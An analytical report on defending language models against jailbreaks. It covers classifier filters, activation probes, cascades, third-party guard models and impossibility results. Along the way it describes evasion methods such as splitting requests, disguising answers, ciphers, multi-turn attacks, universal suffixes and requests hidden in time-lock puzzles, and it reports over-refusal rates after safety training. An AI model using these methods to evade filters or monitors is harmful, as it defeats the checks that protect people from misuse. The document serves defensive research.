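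The most likely explanation is that general training in programming teaches most of the skills needed to turn a flaw into an attack. These include reading unfamiliar code, predicting what it will do and fixing one's own failed attempts, all of which good programmers do every day. However, the filter may also have missed some security material, and K3 had already learned about security before the extra training began. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start, which Moonshot could not do with an existing model. A fair comparison would train two programming models from scratch, one without any security material, and measure the gap in their ability to build attacks as their general skill grew.

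Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid pushing freely available models past what the best closed models could already do, and it argued that open models also help defenders check old code. A small reduction can be worthwhile for that aim, but it does much less to defend against jailbreaks, since an attacker who gets past the refusals still has a model that solves four out of five of these tasks.

Data removal works best when harm depends on specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents. It does little to prevent fraud or harassment, where a harmful answer requires only fluent writing and some understanding of people.

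### What stronger training costs

Strengthening a model's refusals usually makes it refuse more harmless requests too. With circuit breakers, the share of harmless requests refused rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. These increases are smaller than the fall in attack success, but they apply to far more requests. Suppose that one request in a thousand is an attack. For every million requests, the Llama 3 figures would mean about 340 fewer harmful answers and 40,000 more refusals of harmless requests. This trade-off may still be worthwhile for the most dangerous subjects, where a single answer could do great damage, but hardly for every subject a provider would prefer to avoid.

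Counting refusals can also miss other losses. The model in *CHASE* refused none of 100 ordinary requests, yet its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50. On a test for excessive caution, it refused more requests than before, mostly ones involving fiction and role-play. As with Claude v1.3 and role-play, the training seems to have made the model more likely to refuse requests in a style that attackers use, as well as harmful requests.

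Repair by training is also slow. After learning of a new attack, a provider has to collect examples, retrain the model, check that nothing else has become worse and release the new version. The check matters because repairs interfere with one another, as the higher scores for translated requests in *CHASE* show. Correcting a mistake in the pre-training data is slower still. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* took little compute to run, but anyone who discovered after training that it had missed a subject would have to train the model again from the beginning or use weaker methods. With an open-weight model, nobody can recall copies of the old version that people have already downloaded.

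### Do new attacks appear after retraining?

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models and found that attacks that disguise the request worked at least some of the time on all of them. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Wei and colleagues had already reported such attacks in 2023, so three years of safety training have evidently not eliminated them. The ranking of the models changed with the method of judging answers, so the study is better evidence that the problem persists than of which model handles it best.

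The hypothesis that jailbreaks follow from ordinary training predicts this recurrence, but incomplete safety training would also produce it. The wider protection achieved in *CHASE* and with latent adversarial training suggests that some of the remaining gaps can be fixed. The side effects of training against different attacks help to separate the two explanations. Training against misleading stories and role-play damaged the model's handling of legitimate ones, as we would expect if the weakness and the useful ability had the same source. Nonsense suffixes have no legitimate use, so a model should be able to resist them without losing much useful ability. Latent adversarial training came close to this on Llama 3, cutting the success rate of GCG suffixes to 0.9% with only small losses elsewhere.

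Suffix attacks may therefore be easier to fix by training than persuasion or role-play, even if all three exploit things that models learn in ordinary training. But the 0.9% comes from a standard search, and a modified search has already succeeded on the original Llama 3 where a standard one mostly failed. To show that training has removed suffix attacks, researchers will have to design a new search for the retrained model and report how much more effort it takes.

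## What do the provider's own filters add?

Besides training its model to refuse, a provider can run filters that block an exchange when the model fails to do so. Outside suppliers sell filters too, but a provider that hosts its model can read the model's internal activity as well as both sides of each exchange. It can also retrain a filter without changing the model, which avoids most of the side effects of further safety training.

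### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic's filters are the best-documented example. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the filters should allow or block. The chemical-weapons version allows explanations of high-school chemistry but blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Automated steps then translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the filters on the results. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for people to collect and label real ones.

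An input filter checks the prompt before the model answers. An output filter checks the answer as the model writes it. At each token t, it estimates

p(the whole answer is harmful | x₁, …, xₜ),

and stops the answer if this probability passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears. The output filter also compensates for shallow safety training, because it can stop a harmful answer at any point.

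Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of them without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters used 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase, about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, was not statistically significant. These filters covered only chemical weapons. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

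Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers on a sample of prompts from human attackers. The attack success rate was about 16% on a model without safety training, 14% on one with it, 2% after adding an input filter and 0.5% with both filters. Even the model without safety training rarely gave a harmful answer, because many attackers had changed the meaning of the question to get past the filters. The filters reduced the success rate on these prompts far more than safety training did. Because the attackers were targeting a filtered system, the comparison probably understates how much safety training helps against plain requests.

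### Tests with human attackers

Anthropic first invited people to attack a prototype filter, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that obtained detailed answers to all ten questions about weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, 183 active participants found none. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how well a filter that a company could use would work.

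One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that a software error was letting through up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. This was an isolated bug, unrelated to how the filter had learned to recognise harm.

In February 2025, Anthropic held a public jailbreaking contest with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the contest. Four got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Participants could rely on an automated grader to learn when an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the contest, although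 it could have repaired them in normal operation.

When Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, with Claude Opus 4, it intended them only to prevent extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were not meant to stop fraud or hacking, jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or requests for single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. The company also exempts some customers with a legitimate need after checking who they are, which partly addresses false claims about permission.

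### Harm that is disguised or split up

Further tests exposed two weaknesses in the first generation of filters. An attacker could get past the input filter by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, because the filter couldn't check what the model did with them. An attacker could also get past the output filter by having the model disguise its answer, for example with harmless names for dangerous substances, because that filter had no access to the prompt that explained the disguise.

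In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate. However, the exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the two filters.

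A filter that reads both sides of a conversation is harder to evade with disguised content, but disguise can still work because the filter has to interpret the code or metaphor. Like the model, it can't connect pieces of a request spread over separate conversations.

### A cheap check before a costly one

A cascade reduces the compute needed for filtering by running a lightweight filter on everything and a better one only on what the first flags. The table shows what happens to a million harmless requests and a thousand attacks in a cascade with invented error rates.

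| | Harmless requests | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Stage one flags | 50,000 (5%) | 950 (95%) |
| Stage two blocks | 500 (1% of those flagged) | 855 (90% of those flagged) |

The first stage wrongly flags about 5% of harmless requests, but the full system refuses only 0.05% of them. The more compute-intensive check runs on about 5% of traffic. If it adds 25% to the compute for each request it examines, average compute rises by about 1.25%, plus the small amount the first stage uses.

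The drawback, shown in the last column, is that 50 of the 145 attacks that get through never reach the better filter. An attack on this cascade has to evade only one of the two stages, whereas defence in depth would require it to pass every safeguard. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, even though that means more false alarms.

### Reading the model's internal activity

For the first stage, Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, like some of those that Kirch and colleagues trained to predict jailbreaks. If hₜ is the model's internal activity at token t, across all layers, the probe calculates

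pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b),

where training sets w and b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Like a refusal score, it measures activity along one direction, but training chooses the direction that best separates harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Averaging the scores over neighbouring tokens keeps a single odd token from setting off an alarm.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the first sentences of a harmful exchange may be harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight during training to the tokens that the probe already scored as suspicious, so it could score a harmless opening as harmless without a large penalty.

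The probe needs very little extra computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. In the paper's example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, the probe did almost as well as a filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

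Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that a model's internal activity is harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final answer. Signs of harm remain inside some jailbroken models, but Yin and colleagues found that attacks can weaken them. The recorded exchanges can't show whether the argument holds, because nobody designed those attacks to fool the probe.

In the final system, the probe screens all traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it flags an exchange, the larger filter examines it, and the decision depends on the combined score

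0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (filter score),

with both scores taken before conversion to probabilities. Anthropic tried the system on real traffic in December 2025. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% overall, close to the invented figures above. It added about 1% to the compute. In 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, human attackers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

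### How much better is the newer system?

The newer system clearly saves compute, but its improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports. That figure compares the newer system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original's 0.38%. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and by that comparison the newer system cut refusals by about a third. An intermediate version, a cascade without a probe, refused less than either, at 0.036%.

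The evidence for greater robustness is also limited because the counts are small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If these occurred independently, attackers would find one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate for the cascade without a probe, the average would be 1.7, and attackers would find one or none nearly half the time. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed between tests. The newer system is probably more robust than the first generation, but these tests don't establish that the probe made it more robust than the intermediate version.

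The results also depend on who the attackers are. Paid participants found no jailbreak that got the intermediate version to answer all eight questions in detail close to an unprotected model's. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Do jailbreaks make models less capable?

A jailbreak that gets past a filter may still produce poor answers, because the model has to follow complicated instructions for disguising the exchange while working on the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first and 49% with the second. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the first attack left the model with little of its ability on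 this test.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, published in May 2026, found much smaller losses in stronger models. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions and measured the relative loss,

(a − a′) / a,

where a is accuracy without the jailbreak and a′ is accuracy with it. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with its reasoning effort set to the maximum. By the same measure, the two attacks on Opus 4 had cost it 56% and 34%.

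The two results are compatible. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and stronger models could decode some ciphers that weaker models could not. The January figures came from an older model, two elaborate attacks and a test that demands a lot of reasoning. In the May study, too, average losses across the models were larger on GPQA Diamond (21.8%) than on questions that mainly test knowledge (12.0%).

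However, averages over all 28 attacks can be misleading because current filters stop most of the attacks. Some complicated ciphers often got past Anthropic's deployed filter, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. One automated attack got past the filter on 92–100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. The accuracy loss is probably small because the attack adds text that makes the filter misclassify the request but leaves the question itself readable. Making the attack better at evading the filter did not increase this loss.

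A provider therefore can't count on jailbreaks to make its model less useful to an attacker. The loss in performance may still matter for long projects, since a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent found an average loss of 40%. All the main tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, and they covered only Claude models.

### Probes at other companies

Google has also deployed probes, in its case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed them. These requests are hard to filter because many harmful ones look like ordinary security work. Unlike Anthropic's exchange classifier, the probes in the study read only the user's input.

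The main difficulty was prompt length. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so if 200 harmful tokens score 10 each and 99,800 others score 0, the average is only 0.02. Such a probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Taking the highest single score instead can cause false alarms. One probe of this type caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that averages scores over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

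Their cascade accepts prompts that the probe scores below one threshold, blocks those above a second, and sends the uncertain ones in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, though the difference was within the margin of uncertainty, at about a fiftieth of the cost. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage looks for dangerous topics such as biology rather than signs of a jailbreak.

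Both parts of Google's cascade missed many harmful requests that another model had rewritten as stories. The selected probe missed 42% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Reflection AI, which develops a model called Beam, built a newer probe. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) labelled separate passages in long records of AI agents at work to teach the probe where the harm occurred. They set each filter's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. The probe then detected 93.1% of harmful passages in new sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, which read only the text.

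This doesn't show that reading internal activity adds 20 percentage points, because the probe had learned from over a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. Anthropic trained both its probe and its text filters for the task, which makes its comparison fairer in this respect, and the probe did about as well as the best text filter. Internal activity seems valuable mainly because reading it takes little compute and leads to different mistakes from those text filters make.

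Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded on Beam. The attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when attacks that the probe flagged by the end of the answer were counted as blocked. But the probe still missed at least one successful attack on 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, even though the attacker had received no feedback from it.

Even a probe that needs little compute can slow the service, because the system has to hold back each token until the probe has scored it. With 64 users at once, running the probe on the same chips as the model cut output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own chip, output fell by only 0.6%, but the provider needed five chips instead of four.

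### Repair after a jailbreak is reported

Since some attacks will get through, a provider also needs to repair its filters quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that starts from a single successful example of an attack. A language model writes many variations on it, each aimed at a different harmful request. The provider then retrains the filter on these variations and on harmless prompts, which discourage it from blocking everything with a similar format.

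The test used six kinds of attack and about 1,000 variations of each. Attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions, such as requests in a cipher absent from the repair data. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Generating more variations helped much more than using a stronger model to write them.

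Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from its first invited attackers. It trained a filter on variations of the earlier half, then tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of harmless advanced biology questions that the filter blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Making the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deployment could add days.

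Splitting the prompts by date makes the test more realistic, because the filter is tested on what attackers tried next. But those attackers were still targeting the old filter, so the result doesn't show how well the repaired filter would withstand an adaptive attack.

Repair also depends on someone noticing the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assumed that a slower check could identify successful attacks after the model had answered. Anthropic looks for them with larger filters that review past exchanges, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and contractors who monitor forums and black markets. In May 2025, it forecast, based on the speed of repair, that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available for no more than one day in every five to ten. The forecast didn't cover jailbreaks that attackers kept to themselves.

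## What can a third party's filter do?

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't retrain the model or change the provider's filters, but it can add a filter from another supplier. Most of these filters can access only the model's input and output text, so they can't use the probes of internal activity that let some of the provider's own filters run with so little compute.

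### What outside suppliers offer

Some outside filters are open guard models, which a deployer can download and run. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of jailbreak filters, describes the original Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 that Meta fine-tuned to detect harmful text and name the category of harm. Cloud platforms also sell filtering along with computing. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft Azure, which includes content filters in its AI services.

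Specialist vendors sell separate products, such as TypeSafe AI's Jev, which *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) calls a "typed decision model". The developer writes a question, such as whether a message asks for help with fraud, and lists the possible answers. Jev returns a probability for each answer in about 0.3 seconds and writes no text. Developers also use it to sort documents and choose actions for AI agents.

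| Kind of filter | Example | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open guard model | Llama Guard | The prompts and answers that the deployer passes to it | The guarded model's internal activity, and anything the deployer leaves out |
| Cloud platform's filter | Azure's content filters | The exchanges that go through the platform | What users do elsewhere in the deployer's product |
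| Specialist vendor's product | Jev | The deployer's question and the text to be judged | The guarded model's internal activity, and other conversations unless the deployer sends them |

The filter's supplier may also provide models. For example, Llama Guard is a third-party filter when it guards another company's model, but not when Meta uses it to guard Llama.

### Why a deployer might want one

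An outside filter can enforce rules that the provider doesn't know about. A provider writes one policy for all its customers, but a homework service for children may want to block gambling tips that a general assistant can reasonably give. With a product like Jev, the deployer can write that rule as a question. The filter can only make the product stricter, though, because it can't make the model answer a request the provider has trained it to refuse.

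A filter that reads only text works with any model, so a deployer can keep it when changing providers. The supplier can also update it without retraining the model, and in some designs without retraining the filter either. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that collects published jailbreak prompts and summaries of attack methods, then compares each new prompt with them. If it misses an attack when checking the prompt but catches it when checking the answer, it adds the prompt to the collection. When it started with an empty collection, its average detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts.

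Chang and colleagues tested the full system on three models with weak safety training. On one of them, ChatGLM3-6B, it detected 93.9% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4 and 39.6% for OpenAI's moderation service. The system had an advantage on well-known jailbreaks because it collects them. It caught every example of two famous role-play prompts, but only 70–77% of the prompts that one automated attack had refined against the three models. Chang and colleagues did not test any attack adapted to the filter itself.

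These results suggest that outside filters are most valuable where the model's own refusals are weak. Such filters also let a deployer avoid relying on the provider's judgement of what is dangerous, which may reflect the provider's commercial interests. But a filter from another supplier isn't necessarily independent. *GuardrailAgent* ran on GPT-4.1-mini in the main tests, so it may fail in some of the same cases as OpenAI's models.

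### Nine filters compared

Suppliers usually test their filters on attacks they chose themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. Wang, Ji and colleagues tested nine filters, in 13 versions, against the same nine kinds of attack. The attacks included 1,000 handwritten jailbreaks from the internet, GCG suffixes, requests in Bengali and two attacks spread over several turns. The filters guarded Llama 3 8B, which has fairly strong safety training, and Vicuna 13B, which is much easier to jailbreak. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer scored 5.

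The table shows average attack success rates for some of the filters. Each kind of attack has equal weight.

| Filter | What it reads | Llama 3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama Guard | Prompt | 22.7% | 50.6% |
| Llama Guard | Prompt and answer | 22.5% | 50.3% |
| GradientCuff | Gradients inside the guarded model | 14.8% | 41.1% |
| WildGuard | Prompt | 14.3% | 18.5% |
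| WildGuard | Prompt and answer | 15.8% | 22.5% |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt and answer | 14.1% | 19.2% |

The 62.3% for unprotected Vicuna is the average of the nine rates in the study, which itself gives 64.9%.

The best filter, GuardReasoner, is a language model that reasons step by step before it decides. With it, Vicuna was almost as hard to jailbreak as Llama 3. GradientCuff, which needs access to the guarded model, did much worse on Vicuna than on Llama 3. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the filter's reliance on the model's own alignment. If a model barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, its internal signals do little to help a filter identify the harmful ones. A filter that judges harm independently can therefore be a better choice for a weakly aligned model.

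Most of the remaining failures come from one multi-turn attack, which uses other language models to plan a conversation and revise it as the target responds. On Llama 3, it succeeded on 91% of requests without a filter, 64% with GradientCuff, and 85–97% with every other filter. Some filtered rates were higher than the unfiltered one because the researchers ran the attack afresh each time, with only 100 requests. Across the other attacks, GuardReasoner's check on the prompt cut average success from 15% to 4% on Llama 3 and from 58% to 6% on Vicuna.

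Even the filters that read the answer as well as the prompt failed against this attack. The harm may be hard to recognise in any one exchange, or the filters may have been trained on too few long conversations. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison is the best available guide to how outside filters differ, but its numbers are old. It used the first Llama Guard, from 2023, and neither guarded model is close to today's commercial ones. Most of the attacks also were not designed to get past the filter, so the low rates may not hold against attacks that are.

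### Context, delay and false alarms

Some requests are dangerous only in a particular setting. An instruction to light a candle, for example, may be safe in one room and a fire hazard in another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six filters on AI agents that control a robot in a simulated home.

With GPT-4o planning the robot's actions and no filter in place, five kinds of attack caused the intended harm 47.7% of the time on average. Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading only the instruction, let 40.0% of the unsafe instructions through and reduced the rate of harm to 20.1%. When it also received the view from the robot's camera, it let 54.5% through and the rate of harm rose to 28.6%. The filter seems to have given less weight to the warning signs in the text when it also had the image, which suggests that more context helps only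 if the filter has learned how to use it.

The delay a filter adds depends on where it sits and how much it reasons. In the comparison of nine filters, most added no more than about half a second. Those that read only the prompt often added almost nothing, and could save time by blocking a request before the model wrote an answer. GuardReasoner's prompt check was the main exception, and it also used the most memory.

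False alarms were a bigger problem. One filter blocked 22.1% of a set of harmless requests chosen because they look harmful. WildGuard blocked over 10% of that set when given only the prompt, but under 5% when also given the answer. This is a good reason to check answers even when it slows the product down, since many alarming questions have harmless answers.

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) found a similar trade-off in newer products. It compared Jev with two open guard models and with five general language models, including GPT-6 Astra, used as judges. Jev took 0.7 seconds per decision, while the language models took 4 to 24. However, Jev flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9–17% for the language models. A deployer could accept that rate if a flag only triggered a closer check, but a filter that blocked 27% of harmless requests on its own would be unacceptable in most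 products.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave the filter out. A company that builds a chatbot on such a model can still use a filter against its customers' jailbreaks, but that filter doesn't stop people who download the same model to misuse it.

### When two filters miss the same attacks

Adding an outside filter to the provider's own safeguards is a form of defence in depth. How much it helps depends on whether the layers make different mistakes. For two filters A and B,

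P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed).

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first. If the filters' errors are independent, the second misses 10% of those 100, so 10 attacks (1%) get past both. If attacks that get past one filter tend to get past the other, the second might miss half of the 100, so 50 attacks (5%) get past both. In either case, each filter misses 10% when tested alone, so testing them separately can't show which case applies.

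A second filter also adds false alarms. If two filters each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they block 9.75%. Similar filters would block fewer harmless requests because their errors overlap, but they also provide less protection.

The results from Wang and colleagues allow a rough check on whether Llama Guard and a model's own refusals fail independently. Given only the prompt, Llama Guard let through 56.3% of the 1,000 handwritten jailbreaks. If it had been equally likely to let through successful and unsuccessful ones, the success rate on each model would have fallen to 56.3% of its original value.

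| Model | Success without the filter | Expected with it, if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 7.8% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| Vicuna | 47.4% | 26.7% | 19.4% |

On Llama 3, the filter let through about 79% of the jailbreaks that worked, compared with its average of 56%. GCG suffixes show the same pattern on a smaller sample. They succeeded on 13% of requests to Llama 3, and Llama Guard let through 39% of all requests with these suffixes. If the two outcomes were independent, about 5% of requests would both get past the filter and jailbreak the model, but 10% did.

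The filter did better on Vicuna than independence predicts, probably because Vicuna answers many openly harmful requests, which a filter can easily recognise. Llama 3 already refuses most of those, so the attacks that get past it are hard to recognise. A filter's average catch rate can therefore overstate how much it would add to a well-defended model. A deployer should test the filter on attacks that the model and the provider's filters have already failed to stop.

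Different types of filter may still make the same mistakes. *Think Before You Act* (2026) cites a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which Jev's errors overlapped with those of language models acting as judges. Jev and the judges were grading finished answers rather than detecting jailbreaks, so the amount of overlap may differ for jailbreak filters. Still, filters trained on the same public collections of attacks, or built from similar language models, would plausibly miss some of the same attacks.

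### Universal suffixes against decision models

Filters can have universal weaknesses too. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that short universal suffixes, one for each of nine classification tasks, reversed 114 of 264 correct decisions by Jev on documents that weren't used to find the suffixes. None of the decisions changed without a suffix.

The 43% comes from nine tasks that asked ordinary questions, such as whether a news story was about sport, so it does not estimate how often an attacker could defeat a safety filter. Jev also had to recognise unsafe behaviour in two sets of records of AI agents at work, and universal suffixes reversed 9 of 30 decisions in one set and 1 of 30 in the other. These results are more relevant, but the samples are small and the records are not jailbreak prompts. The suffixes also only had to change Jev's decision, whereas a jailbreak has to work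 on the guarded model too. All the results come from a single product.

Jev is another example of how fixed tests can mislead, since common prompt injections had not changed a single correct answer in 10,240 tests. Sharing one general-purpose model among many products also carries a risk. Suffixes made for one task reversed an average of 18% of decisions on the others, and one suffix reversed 90–100% on five other tasks. An attacker might therefore learn how to mislead one company's filter by studying another company's use of the same model.

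Language models that act as judges aren't clearly safer. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, an adaptive search fooled GPT-6 Astra on 11 of 50 requests and Jev on 5, though chance could explain the difference.

Jev writes no answers, so it has no refusals for a suffix to suppress. As with GPT-2, a failure of refusal training can't explain its weakness. A filter built from similar technology may therefore have part of the problem it is supposed to solve.

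### Can a filter be weaker than the model it guards?

Outside filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard, because a filter of equal size would roughly double the computing needed. Llama Guard 4, for example, has about 12 billion parameters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, a 2025 paper by Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and four others, proves that this difference in size can make reliable filtering impossible.

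The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. In the original version, the maker multiplies two large secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n. Someone who doesn't know p and q has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. The assumption is that nobody can do this much faster, even with many processors, because each step needs the result of the one before. The maker can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

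For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77 and the solver has to square ten times. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, the primes would be hundreds of digits long and t could be in the billions.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. A language model that writes text needs random numbers to choose among likely words, and the attacker supplies these digits instead. The result is an innocent-looking prompt. A suitably built model can recover the digits from the prompt, solve the puzzle and carry out the hidden request. A filter F that has much less computing time can't tell such prompts from ordinary ones:

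P(F blocks an attack prompt) ≈ P(F blocks an innocent prompt).

If a third party's filter lets nearly all innocent prompts through, it also lets nearly all these attacks through. This holds even if the attacker and the model share no secret. For the case where they do share one, the paper proves a stronger result that applies even to filters with more computing time than the model. That result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

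The argument assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model and can't read its parameters, and that there are many possible innocent prompts. The last condition fails for some narrow products. If users can only pick from 50 approved questions, the deployer can check all 50 in advance, so an attacker can't hide a puzzle in a prompt.

### Do the cryptographic results of 2026 matter?

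On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The statement doesn't name the algorithms. If one of the weaknesses made it easy to find p and q from n, anyone could use the maker's shortcut, and the original puzzle would no longer defeat a filter.

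The theorem might still hold if that puzzle were broken. Researchers have built other time-lock puzzles from a version of "learning with errors", a lattice problem that may withstand even quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses don't affect the American government's post-quantum standards, some of which also rely on lattice problems. That is reassuring for the newer puzzles, but it isn't direct evidence that they are secure, because they rely on their own version of the problem being hard.

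If every time-lock puzzle failed, the impossibility proof would no longer hold, but that wouldn't show that a weak filter can guard a strong model.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that there is a model for which filtering fails. That model has a special mode that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds, and the 2025 paper concedes that this behaviour may be contrived. Ball, Gluch and colleagues reply that an outside filter must work without knowledge of the model's internals, so a single counterexample rules out a general guarantee. They are right, but a deployer only needs a filter that makes attacks on one particular model rare and difficult, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that is possible.

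Ball and colleagues also ran a small experiment to connect the theory to practice. Of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard 2 let 34.4% through and ShieldGemma, a small guard model from Google, let 79.5% through. Disguising the prompts so that the model had to do extra work to read them usually raised these rates. This fits the idea that attackers can exploit the gap between filter and model, but better training might close much of that gap, since the disguises were far simpler than the puzzles in the proof. The high rates without any disguise were due to weak filters and are unrelated to the theorem.

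A second theorem covers filters that read answers. It describes answers whose harm no efficient filter can detect, even one with more computing power than the model. But it defines harm by an outside measure that can take far longer to compute than the time available to either the filter or the model. The theorem could be relevant to a complicated business plan whose damage appears only years later. It is less relevant to instructions for making a weapon, which an expert can recognise by reading them. According to the paper, output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to judge.

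Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's parameters and computing resources comparable to those spent on capability. As practical advice, this goes further than their proof. But the proof does give a reason to be careful with cascades in which a small outside filter determines what a larger one receives, because the small filter is the weak observer described in the theorem. A provider's probe doesn't have the same limitation, since it reads the results of the model's own computation.

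### Harm assembled from harmless parts

Some attacks would defeat even a filter that judged every exchange perfectly. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues point out in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a person can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. Their example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its components, such as a function that encrypts a file, are also parts of legitimate software, so a filter that blocked them all would also block ordinary programming.

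The attacker has to know how the pieces fit together, which limits how much the model contributes. But Glukhov and colleagues note that the model may also be able to supply the overall plan, in another harmless-looking conversation. This would help a beginner more than a skilled criminal, who already has the plan.

They present two more theoretical limits. The first uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine from a program's code whether its behaviour is acceptable. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly cover real ones, but decades of trouble with virus detection suggest that the practical problem is also hard.

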